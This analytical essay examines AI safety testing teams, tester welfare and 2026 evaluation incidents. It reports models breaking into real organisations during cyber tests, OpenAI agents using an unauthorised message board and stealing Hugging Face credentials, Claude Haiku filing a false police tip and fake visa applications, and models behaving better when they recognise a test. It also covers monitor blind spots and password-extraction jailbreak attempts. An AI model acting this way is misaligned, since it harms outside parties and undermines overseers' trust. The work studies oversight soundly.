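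The sources were unnamed, and several probably had a grievance. The reports are also less independent than they seem, since Quartz was repeating Fortune, and the team member in OODA Loop's account may have been one of Fortune's sources. But six people is a fair number for a small team, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The reports are good evidence that the team got much less than it expected, but nobody published figures showing exactly how much it got.

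Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) later reported that eight more researchers had left by August, including John Schulman, another founder.

In Hackman's terms, the team had a compelling purpose and very able people but lacked organisational support, and then it lost its stability. Sutskever was about as senior an advocate as a team could have, but he had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, so Sutskever's influence may have been weak when the team needed it most. A team that relies on one powerful person for protection can lose its resources when that person loses an unrelated dispute.

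We can't tell how the missing chips affected the team's results, because no similar team got its full share. More computing power might have produced a breakthrough or a lot of inconclusive experiments. A laboratory that wants outsiders to believe its promise of computing power could state the amount in chip-hours per quarter, say who may cut it, and publish how much the team received.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since then. In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving and that the company was breaking up his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its members elsewhere. The team's job had been to explain the company's mission to staff and the public.

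Neither team's main job was testing models, so these changes are weak evidence of how well OpenAI tests them. Even disbanding a testing team could have mixed effects, because testers who move into a product group may see designs earlier but become less independent. Outsiders would learn much more from the number of testers, their budget and their reporting line before and after the change than from the team's name.

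### Time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. According to the newspaper's sources, some testers had less than a week for o3. OpenAI had tested the earlier GPT-4 for about six months, and one person involved said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

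OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but METR also said publicly that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

Both sides could be right, because a faster team needs fewer days. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of finding a particular serious flaw on each working day. It has about a 23% chance of finding the flaw in 5 days, 40% in 10 days and 95% in 60 days. If automation tripled its daily chance to 15%, it would have a 56% chance in 5 days. That is more than double the 23% without automation, but much lower than the 95% for 60 days without it.

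Automation also speeds up some parts of the work more than others. A biologist still needs time to read the replies, and people need time to think of new attacks. The two-month delay in finding some of GPT-4's abilities suggests that a very short test is most likely to miss flaws that take some understanding of the model to find. The account of that delay is one person's recollection, though, and testers may now know better where to look.

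Published testing periods are hard to compare. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which is more than some testers reportedly had for o3 but far less than the six months for GPT-4. That figure doesn't show how long Anthropic's own staff spent. It also doesn't show how much work was done, since ten days is 20 days of work for a team of two and 100 for a team of ten. It would be more useful to publish the total working time, which version of the model the testers had, and whether they could get an extension if they found something strange on the last day.

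A team leader can help by asking for time early, before anyone has announced a release date. She can also tell executives what a shorter test would leave out, for example, "If we stop on Friday, nobody will have tested long conversations." Executives who refuse then have to accept a specific gap, whereas they can easily refuse a request that says only "We need another week."

### Strain on testers

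Red teamers who test for abuse, extremism or self-harm may spend all day getting a model to produce disturbing material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that employers should treat this as a workplace hazard. They call the job interactional labour, because testers play a malicious person, imagine the harm that person could do, record what the model produces and start again.

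The closest large body of evidence is on content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts from online platforms. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. Distress was higher among those who saw disturbing content more often. But some moderators screen thousands of images or videos a day, many showing real victims, so red teamers may not experience the same level of distress.

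Red teaming may be worse than content moderation in one respect, because red teamers help to make harmful material that moderators only see. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text, which is closer to attacking a chatbot. The experiment shows that pretending to do harm can be stressful at the time, but not that the stress lasts.

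Direct evidence on the psychological effects of red-teaming is limited and mixed. In interviews that Pendse and colleagues cite, red teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, but participants in Anthropic's early red-teaming exercise felt positive about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on these effects. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) observes that non-disclosure agreements often hide the work from researchers.

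Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from other professions. Actors use routines to leave a role behind, and red teamers could likewise work under a separate username and talk afterwards about how the role felt. Managers could vary people's assignments, as some social-work managers do, and employ current or former red teamers to notice when a colleague is struggling. Contractors may need health cover, since many don't get it through the company whose model they test.

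Some of these practices could also improve the work. Testers who meet to talk about a hard week will probably swap techniques too. Other practices have drawbacks, because a tester who switches between testing for extremism and testing for fraud every month has less time to become an expert in either.

Nobody appears to have measured whether such support reduces turnover among red teamers or improves their findings, but it could plausibly help in two ways. First, the interviews suggest that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. If the best attackers are the most likely to burn out, a laboratory could lose a large share of its findings when one of them resigns. Second, moderators often become desensitised to what they see, and a tester who has read 5,000 hateful replies might likewise start marking milder ones as harmless. A laboratory could check for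 this by slipping the same 50 replies into each tester's work every few months and seeing whether the ratings change.

Even if support reduces turnover, the gain in output might be small. Suppose a team has ten testers, four leave each year, and each replacement takes three months to become useful. The team loses 12 of its 120 months of work, or 10%. If support halves the number who leave, the team regains 5%. An hour of debriefing in a 40-hour week takes 2.5% of the team's time, so the net gain is 2.5%. If support only cuts the number who leave from four to three, the team regains 2.5%, the same amount of time it spends debriefing.

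Laboratories have a duty of care to support testers because the work may harm them, whether or not support helps them find more flaws. Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support to the protective clothing that hospitals give their staff. Hospitals provide that clothing regardless of its effect on productivity. A laboratory that justified support only by better findings would have a reason to withdraw it if a study found no improvement, or if it could replace exhausted testers cheaply. Laboratories should study the effect on findings separately.

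## Coordination between organisations and the testing incidents of 2026

A good leader can look after her own testers, but a test often depends on people at other organisations. A developer supplies the model, a contractor may build the simulated network that the model attacks, and another company may supply the software that the network runs on. In 2026 several tests harmed organisations that had no part in them.

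### Teams that depend on other teams

Psychologists call a group of teams a multiteam system when the teams have their own goals but need one another to reach a shared one. In a cyber evaluation, the developer wants a result before the release date, the contractor wants to deliver a realistic test on time, and the software supplier wants its product to keep running. All three need containment, the limits that keep a test from affecting outside systems, but it may not be anyone's main job.

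*Improving Cybersecurity Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Skills, Dynamics and Effectiveness* (Pfleeger, 2017) describes research on the people who deal with computer network break-ins. The researchers held 52 focus groups with about 150 participants and interviewed 28 representatives of multiteam systems. They concluded that a group of teams can fail through mistrust or poor communication even if each team works well internally. In some cases, analysts who thought their own team was strong trusted other teams less.

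Pfleeger also points out that when someone sends information to a whole team or organisation, it may be unclear who should respond. The same can happen with a safety check that two companies share. Suppose a company carries out a check 90% of the time when it knows the job is its own, so the check is missed 10% of the time. If two companies share the job and each does it only 30% of the time because it expects the other to, the check is missed 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

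Suggested remedies include handoff checklists and a named person in each team who handles communication with the others. They come mostly from interviews, surveys and earlier research, so they are plausible but unproven. They may also be harder to apply between companies. Two teams in one company usually have a common boss who can decide who does what, but a developer and a contractor may have only a contract to rely on.

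### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They called such places high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five habits these organisations share. Their staff look for small signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, keep track of front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

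Critics doubt that these habits explain the good records. The researchers studied only organisations that already had few accidents, so they couldn't tell whether similar organisations with many accidents had the same habits. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that serious accidents are bound to happen however well people run them. US nuclear weapons had an excellent safety record, but in 1993 Scott Sagan examined it and found a series of near misses, so luck may have contributed. Sagan later warned that backups can make people careless if each person expects another check to catch errors.

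Reports on accidents have the opposite problem, because they cover only failures. Suppose security staff ignore 200 unusual alerts in a year, and ignoring one of them leads to a break-in. Investigators will find that staff ignored a warning, but nobody will investigate the 199 times when doing so did no harm. The incidents of 2026 can show how coordination broke down, but not how often the same weaknesses cause no trouble.

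### Anthropic and Irregular

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular and said that neither company knew the connection was open.

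Anthropic began looking through its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, found the three cases the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

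In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

It isn't clear whose job it was to confirm that the tests were sealed off. Anthropic wrote in July that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly, but it didn't say which of them was supposed to. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked who, "if anyone", was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and complained that the company hadn't answered when he first asked. If a named person had the job and neglected it, Anthropic or Irregular needs to find out why; otherwise, they need to assign it to someone.

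Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* suggests a possible cause of the misunderstanding. It calls internet access "at times critical" for a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic wrote its prompts on the assumption that there was no access. An engineer at Irregular could therefore have seen an open connection without finding it odd, while Anthropic's staff had no reason to look for one. This is an inference, since neither company has explained exactly what the other misunderstood.

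Irregular says it normally checks that the invented company in a test doesn't share a name with a real one, but in one scenario the check missed a little-known website. It also says that clients usually want results from at least thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular doesn't blame the deadline, but a short deadline leaves less time to question the set-up.

### Monitoring that missed the break-ins

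According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a security drive in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But the drive missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

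Sampling is a poor way to catch something this rare. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A reviewer, human or automated, would then have had to recognise the problem.

Recognising an attack on a real company is hard because the models are supposed to attack things in these tests. Irregular says that existing monitors also flag most of the legitimate attacks. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 runs attack a real company, and a monitor flags nine of those and only 20% of the others. It would raise about 20,000 alarms, of which nine would be real. A person who reads 100 alarms a day would need about 200 days to read them all.

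If the monitor had a list of the exercise's targets, it might flag only 0.1% of the harmless runs. That would leave about 109 alarms, of which one in 12 would be real. The contractor chooses the targets, so a developer that wants to monitor the test needs the contractor's list. Good monitoring therefore depends on coordination between the companies as well as on better software.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and then resumed them under new rules. Partners should now verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. Every prompt should state which systems the model may attack, and a monitor given those limits should watch each run and alert a person if the model breaks them. Irregular plans to write down each test's assumptions with the customer and to recheck invented names before each run. It is also setting up an internal team to challenge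 the company's assumptions about containment.

These changes fit the failures the companies describe, but it is too early to know whether they work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that serious preventative controls at AI companies "still seem to be missing".

Another case shows that a list of limits can be incomplete. *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, izvestia.kiev.ua's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out tasks on random websites. Anthropic had forbidden it to create accounts or buy things, but hadn't properly limited its use of online forms. The model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and submitted 20 applications for US visas. Anthropic noticed only in late September, when it rechecked the test results.

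### One contractor and several laboratories

Irregular tested models for several developers, so the same mistake affected more than one of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration by the contractor, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue that others had already disclosed. Irregular also lists Google as a customer, but this doesn't show that the problem affected a Google model.

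The companies' accounts don't quite match. Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the duplicated company name, which it says affected several customers. Otherwise, either Irregular is understating the problem or the two companies count scenarios differently.

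Irregular was probably best placed to notice a pattern, because each developer could see only its own models' runs. But according to Anthropic, Irregular learned of the open connection from Anthropic's review. A contractor that serves competitors can't easily show one client's transcripts to another. Irregular also waited to publish its account until all the relevant customers had commented. It now says companies should agree in advance on how to share such evidence.

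When laboratories share one contractor, its mistakes affect all of them, but one fix can also protect them all. If each laboratory had its own contractor, a single mistake would do less damage, but each contractor might have to learn the same lesson separately.

A test can be unsafe even when its staff know that the models have internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models access in one exercise and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, ComplexDiscovery reports. The institute found no resulting harm. Its staff at least knew that the models could reach real people, so they had a reason to watch for such actions.

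### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI itself set up the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, using its own research systems, so the main coordination failures were between its teams. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, published the same day, describe several warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
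| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board in June |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cyber evaluation that were using the board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 4–5 | An internal server failed, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
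| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. OpenAI's staff had seen the first of these warning signs more than six weeks earlier, and two weeks before the break-in they had traced the agents' activity to a cyber evaluation.

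OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the message board existed. But one of its teams had seen the board in May, and its responders had identified it on June 27. That information hadn't reached the people who needed it. This resembles the meetings in which a team overlooks a fact that only one member knows, except that here the knowledge was divided between teams.

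The response on July 5 also shows how a team can do its own job well while the wider system fails. The security staff took the damaged server offline, removed exposed credentials and reported a flaw to the company that made the software. These were sensible repairs, but they didn't explain why the agents were working together, and the evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI doesn't describe the restart in quite these terms, so the contrast between repairing the server and understanding the agents is partly an inference.

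OpenAI and Hugging Face might also have found the connection sooner. They were in touch on July 17, but OpenAI was asking as a customer that might have lost data, not as a possible source of the attack. On July 20 they compared evidence and found that some of the stolen credentials matched. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first saw that name, so an earlier comparison might not have revealed the connection.

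### Who can stop a test

On June 27, the run continued because staff didn't think they had to stop it. OpenAI has since decided to define which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The new rule makes sense if a pause costs much less than a break-in. If a pause costs $20,000 in lost time and a break-in costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.4% ($20,000 ÷ $5 million). An on-call engineer may still be reluctant to pause, because it annoys her colleagues at once, while the harm from a break-in would mostly fall on strangers. A rule that she should pause eases some of that pressure.

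OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight from the same incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had received one on June 27. Anthropic found a similar problem when human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

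### Who wrote the accounts

Most of the evidence about the companies' failures comes from their own reports, and their first accounts can change. In July, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. In September it withdrew much of this explanation. It said that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. The break-ins still required the open connection, but Anthropic now thinks its first account overstated how much the set-up explained.

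Outsiders have interpreted OpenAI's account more harshly than the company did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argues that OpenAI's monitoring and governance had significant gaps. Both draw on OpenAI's own report, so they interpret its facts but don't independently confirm them.

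METR and Redwood Research collected independent evidence, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That scope excludes the sightings in May, the decision on June 27 and the response to the server failure. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for information about what its staff knew before the evaluations resumed, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how those staff responded.

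METR's investigation of Anthropic has broader terms. It was to last at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could therefore ask the staff involved who they thought was checking the connection. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the investigation is separate from METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research.

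## How AI laboratories differ from the teams psychologists have studied

Most measurements of what makes teams work come from people such as nurses, furniture makers and students solving puzzles. Applying them to an AI laboratory takes an argument with two premises:

1. A factor, such as psychological safety, predicts performance in the teams that researchers have studied.
2. AI testing teams resemble those teams in the respects that make the factor matter.

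A factor that predicts performance in the teams psychologists have studied should also predict it in AI testing teams, if the two kinds of team are similar in the ways that matter. That similarity is the doubtful assumption. A difference between the teams matters when it changes how a factor works or how much teams vary in it. For example, nurses work night shifts and most red teamers don't, but that is no reason to think fear keeps only nurses from speaking up.

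### A narrow range of talent

AI laboratories can hire selectively, so their testers probably differ less in skill than people in general. A trait that varies little within a group can't explain much of the difference in its members' results (an effect statisticians call range restriction), even if the trait matters a great deal.

Suppose skill correlates with performance at r among teams in general, and a laboratory's teams have only a fraction u of the usual spread in skill. An extra unit of skill still improves performance by as much as before. Skill then contributes u²r² to the variance in performance instead of r², while everything else still contributes 1 − r². The correlation inside the laboratory is the square root of skill's share of the new total, which simplifies to

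r' = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

If the correlation between skill and performance is normally r = 0.30, it falls to about 0.16 among teams with half the usual spread in skill (u = 0.5). A team above the median in skill would then have a 55% chance of performing above the median, compared with 60% at the usual spread. A laboratory that surveyed its own teams might mistakenly conclude that skill hardly matters and lower its hiring standards.

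Range restriction also makes other factors look more important. Suppose skill accounts for 9% of the variance in performance and psychological safety for 8%, and the two are unrelated. If the spread of skill halves, skill's share drops to about 2.4% and psychological safety's rises to nearly 9%. Psychological safety now looks more than three times as important as skill, although the effect of each is unchanged. This may partly explain why skill seemed to matter so little in Google's study of its already selected staff.

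The puzzle experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues, by contrast, probably makes skill look like a better predictor of performance than it would be among the teams of one laboratory. They recruited online workers and put nearly half of them in pools where everyone was above the median in skill or everyone was below it, which made the effect of skill easier to detect. Only a quarter of random groups of three would be that uniform.

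Selective hiring doesn't always remove differences in ability, though. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 amateur forecasters, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They still differed consistently in accuracy, and their scores on tests of mental ability helped predict who did well. The members of a testing team that includes both a virologist and a hacker may also differ a lot in any particular skill.

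### Finding out whether the answer was right

People improve at judgement partly by discovering their mistakes, which is easier in some AI safety tasks than in others. A red teamer who tries a jailbreak usually knows within seconds whether the model refused, but an evaluator who reports that a model can't help an amateur grow a pathogen may never learn whether that was true.

Forecasting tournaments show how accurate people can be at a hard kind of judgement when they learn whether they were right. The research arm of the US intelligence community sponsored one from 2011 to 2013. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how their group won it. They asked members of the public to estimate the probability of 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date, and then scored the answers.

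They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on every possible outcome, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answered 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams. They also gave some participants about 45 minutes of training in probability. For the second year, they put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five elite teams. The table gives second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

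| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, people with both training and a team scored 28% lower (better) than people with neither. The elite teams did better still, but none of the best 60 forecasters worked alone, so the results don't show how much of that advantage came from the teams and how much from their members' talent. Members of elite teams were also unusually diligent, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

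The tournament also can't show how much the feedback helped, because every forecaster received scores. The researchers suggest that it contributed. Their forecasters' probabilities matched fairly well with how often events happened, as earlier studies had found for weather forecasters, bridge players and people who bet on horses, all of whom regularly learn how their predictions turned out.

A later paper, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, found that the effects of the teams and training on underlying forecasting ability shrank, mostly disappeared or in some cases reversed when its statistical models accounted for other influences on the scores. Mellers and colleagues had earlier found that forecasting later and updating more often did not fully explain why people in teams scored better. Random assignment is still good evidence that teams and training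 improved scores, but it is less clear that they made people better forecasters.

An evaluator gets even less feedback than this, and the feedback can be misleading. Suppose a team judges 100 models, flags 10 as dangerous and clears 90. The developer holds back the 10, so nobody finds out whether the warnings were right. Nine of the 90 cleared models are dangerous, but only three cause an incident that anyone traces to the model. Because the team knows of only three mistakes, it seems to be right about 97% of the models it clears, when the true figure is 90%.

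Experience is therefore a less reliable sign of good judgement in an evaluator than in a nurse or a weather forecaster. Mellers and colleagues cite a study in which the wording of a choice swayed intelligence analysts more than college students, perhaps because the analysts had picked up bad habits in a job with poor feedback. Long-serving evaluators could be at similar risk. Criticism from colleagues and outsiders is more valuable when later events seldom show a team its mistakes.

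Some tests have no settled right answer. Whether Berlusconi left office is a matter of fact, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that the people who build a set of attack prompts decide what counts as harm. In one widely used set, harm means a breach of the model's safety rules, while another uses a list of categories such as violence and self-harm. A tester's answer could therefore be right under only one of these standards.

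Laboratories can create some of the missing feedback by planting a known flaw. They can also ask testers for probabilities on questions that will be answered within weeks, such as "Will the outside evaluators get past this filter before the end of the month?", and then score the forecasts. In the tournament, team members discussed their reasons but could submit their forecasts anonymously. In Medical Xpress' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (2015), Barbara Mellers says this kind of teamwork protects dissent. The scores would show only how well each tester predicts test results, which most evaluators don't currently know about themselves.

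### A changing target

AI testers face a new model every few months, while a furniture company's customers want much the same things from year to year. Some of what the testers learned about the last model no longer applies to the next. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study done largely at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) note that benchmarks need reworking for each model because the tasks become too easy as models become more capable. They add that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

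If each new model blocks 30% of a team's known attacks that still work, only about a third of those attacks will work after three releases (0.7³ = 34%). A team that learns quickly then has an advantage over one that knows a lot. Psychological safety is most strongly linked to learning, which is a reason to expect it to matter more in AI testing than in work that changes less, while long experience with particular attacks should matter less.

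The decay may be slower than this. In the competition with hidden instructions, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too. Knowledge of what makes an attack work probably stays useful longer than any particular prompt. Members of a stable team also know who is good at what, and a new model doesn't make that knowledge obsolete.

### Shares in the company

Many AI testers own shares in the company whose product they judge, so they could profit when a flaw goes unreported, whereas hospital nurses don't usually profit from an unreported drug error. Anthropic's planned share sale increases this financial incentive.

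The forecasters had no such conflict. Mellers and colleagues paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and the Brier score rewarded honesty. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% can expect a score of 0.32. If she reports 5% to please her boss, her expected score worsens to 0.365. An evaluator who lowers a probability in the same way faces no penalty unless someone later scores it.

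Owning shares can give a tester a financial reason to report a flaw. Suppose she owns $2 million in shares and finds a flaw that would delay a release and lower the share price by 1%. Reporting it costs her $20,000. If she stays silent and the released model has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that halves the share price, she loses $50,000 on average, so she is better off reporting the flaw. She would break even if the chance of a scandal were 2%. A shareholder therefore has a reason to report flaws that are likely to embarrass the company, and to overlook flaws that would harm strangers in ways nobody would trace to it.

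When testers share a financial interest in the result, independence matters more in AI testing than research on ordinary teams would suggest. Psychological safety may help less, because people who all gain from the same answer could speak freely and still agree too readily. Cohesion could even harm performance if members who are loyal to one another also share a financial interest. However, no published study appears to compare the findings of testers who own shares with those of testers who don't. Many people also join safety teams because they care about the risks, which could counteract the financial interest.

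### Commercial secrecy

The forecasters worked from public information and could tell their teammates anything. Team members who posted more comments were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2 in each year. AI testers, such as the METR employees inside Anthropic, often can't share what they know, even with others doing the same job.

Chen and colleagues offer weak evidence of how much progress might be lost when rival companies don't share results. They had five AI agents look for ways to reduce a model's sycophancy, its tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief, with and without a shared forum for posting results. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one with the forum, and 17.1% without it. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference may be luck, and AI agents are a poor stand-in for people at rival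 companies.

Building outside contacts is one of the more useful things members of other teams do. Secrecy weakens the case for it in AI laboratories, because contacts can't help much if neither side may describe the problem. A laboratory therefore has more reason to employ several kinds of expert itself instead of consulting specialists elsewhere. Laboratories do publish some of their methods, and Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so secrecy is most limiting for work on unreleased models and unrepaired flaws.

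Researchers have trouble getting access to AI laboratories. The teams that let psychologists study them may be those with the least to hide, so even a good study of AI testers might mainly describe the better-run teams.

### Models that may notice a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, whereas a patient's infection doesn't go away when a doctor looks for it. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness, and developers now check for it. When Chen and colleagues had an AI agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. They also want researchers to develop tests that are hard for a model to recognise.

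Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 2% of dangerous requests in real use. In testing, it recognises 75% of the prompts as tests and answers all of those safely. If it still fails on 2% of the rest, its overall failure rate in the test is 0.5%. A team that sends 520 prompts should then expect about three harmful replies instead of ten, and has a 7% chance of seeing none. Sending 50,000 prompts would make the estimate of the test rate more precise, but it would still be well below the rate in real use.

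An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, so a red team gains less from extra effort than it would against a target that can't react. Knowledge of how models are built becomes more valuable, because the team may have to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test. Research on intelligence analysts applies better than research on nurses, since analysts also study opponents who may know they are being watched, as in Project Looking Glass.

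Evaluation awareness might also make it harmful to reuse a fixed set of prompts, which is otherwise a good habit. A fixed set makes it easier to compare models fairly, but a model may learn to recognise it. One compromise is to fix the scoring rules in advance and write new scenarios for each model, though results from different scenarios are harder to compare.

### Automated attackers

All the research described so far covers teams in which people did the work. AI testers increasingly use software to carry out their attacks on models, and the software is often more successful than people.

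The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a website where people try to make AI models break their rules, for example by revealing a secret password. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

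Automated attacks can succeed through repeated attempts. In one challenge, the user had to make a chatbot reveal a database table named "concessions". A script failed 613 times before it succeeded by asking for "confessions" instead. On another challenge, somebody working by hand needed only 12 attempts, and succeeded by asking the model to write just the answer to a riddle whose answer was the secret.

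The gap of about 22 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because users chose their own method. People who can write a script may be better attackers even without one. The researchers' first sorting rule also labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so it counted anyone who gave up early as a manual attacker. But people tended to automate the hardest challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the site.

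The paper recommends having people invent attacks and letting machines try the variations. That is sensible advice, but the paper's figures don't clearly support it. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, compared with 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work. Some of the second group may have combined the two because they were stuck.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

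Crucible's data end in March 2025, and much of the automation they cover was simple. Agents can now plan their own experiments. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to repair ten kinds of fault in small AI models, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of the model, tested them and built on the results.

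For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost $128 for that time, not counting the chips used for training. One researcher paid $150 an hour for the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

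Chen and colleagues rightly say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good, random error alone would put the top score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the result wasn't just luck, but the size of the agents' lead over people is uncertain.

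This was also repair work, which is the blue team's job. The agents had a score to improve, and someone else had chosen what it measured. An agent looking for a failure that nobody has defined would have no such score to guide it.

The agents tended to propose similar methods, which would be a weakness in a testing team. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on the same basic technique. A team made up of copies of one agent would share that agent's blind spots. Two extra agents had to propose something a judge considered new. They did as well as the others or better on the main score, but in a separate check their methods were much better for one fault and worse for another.

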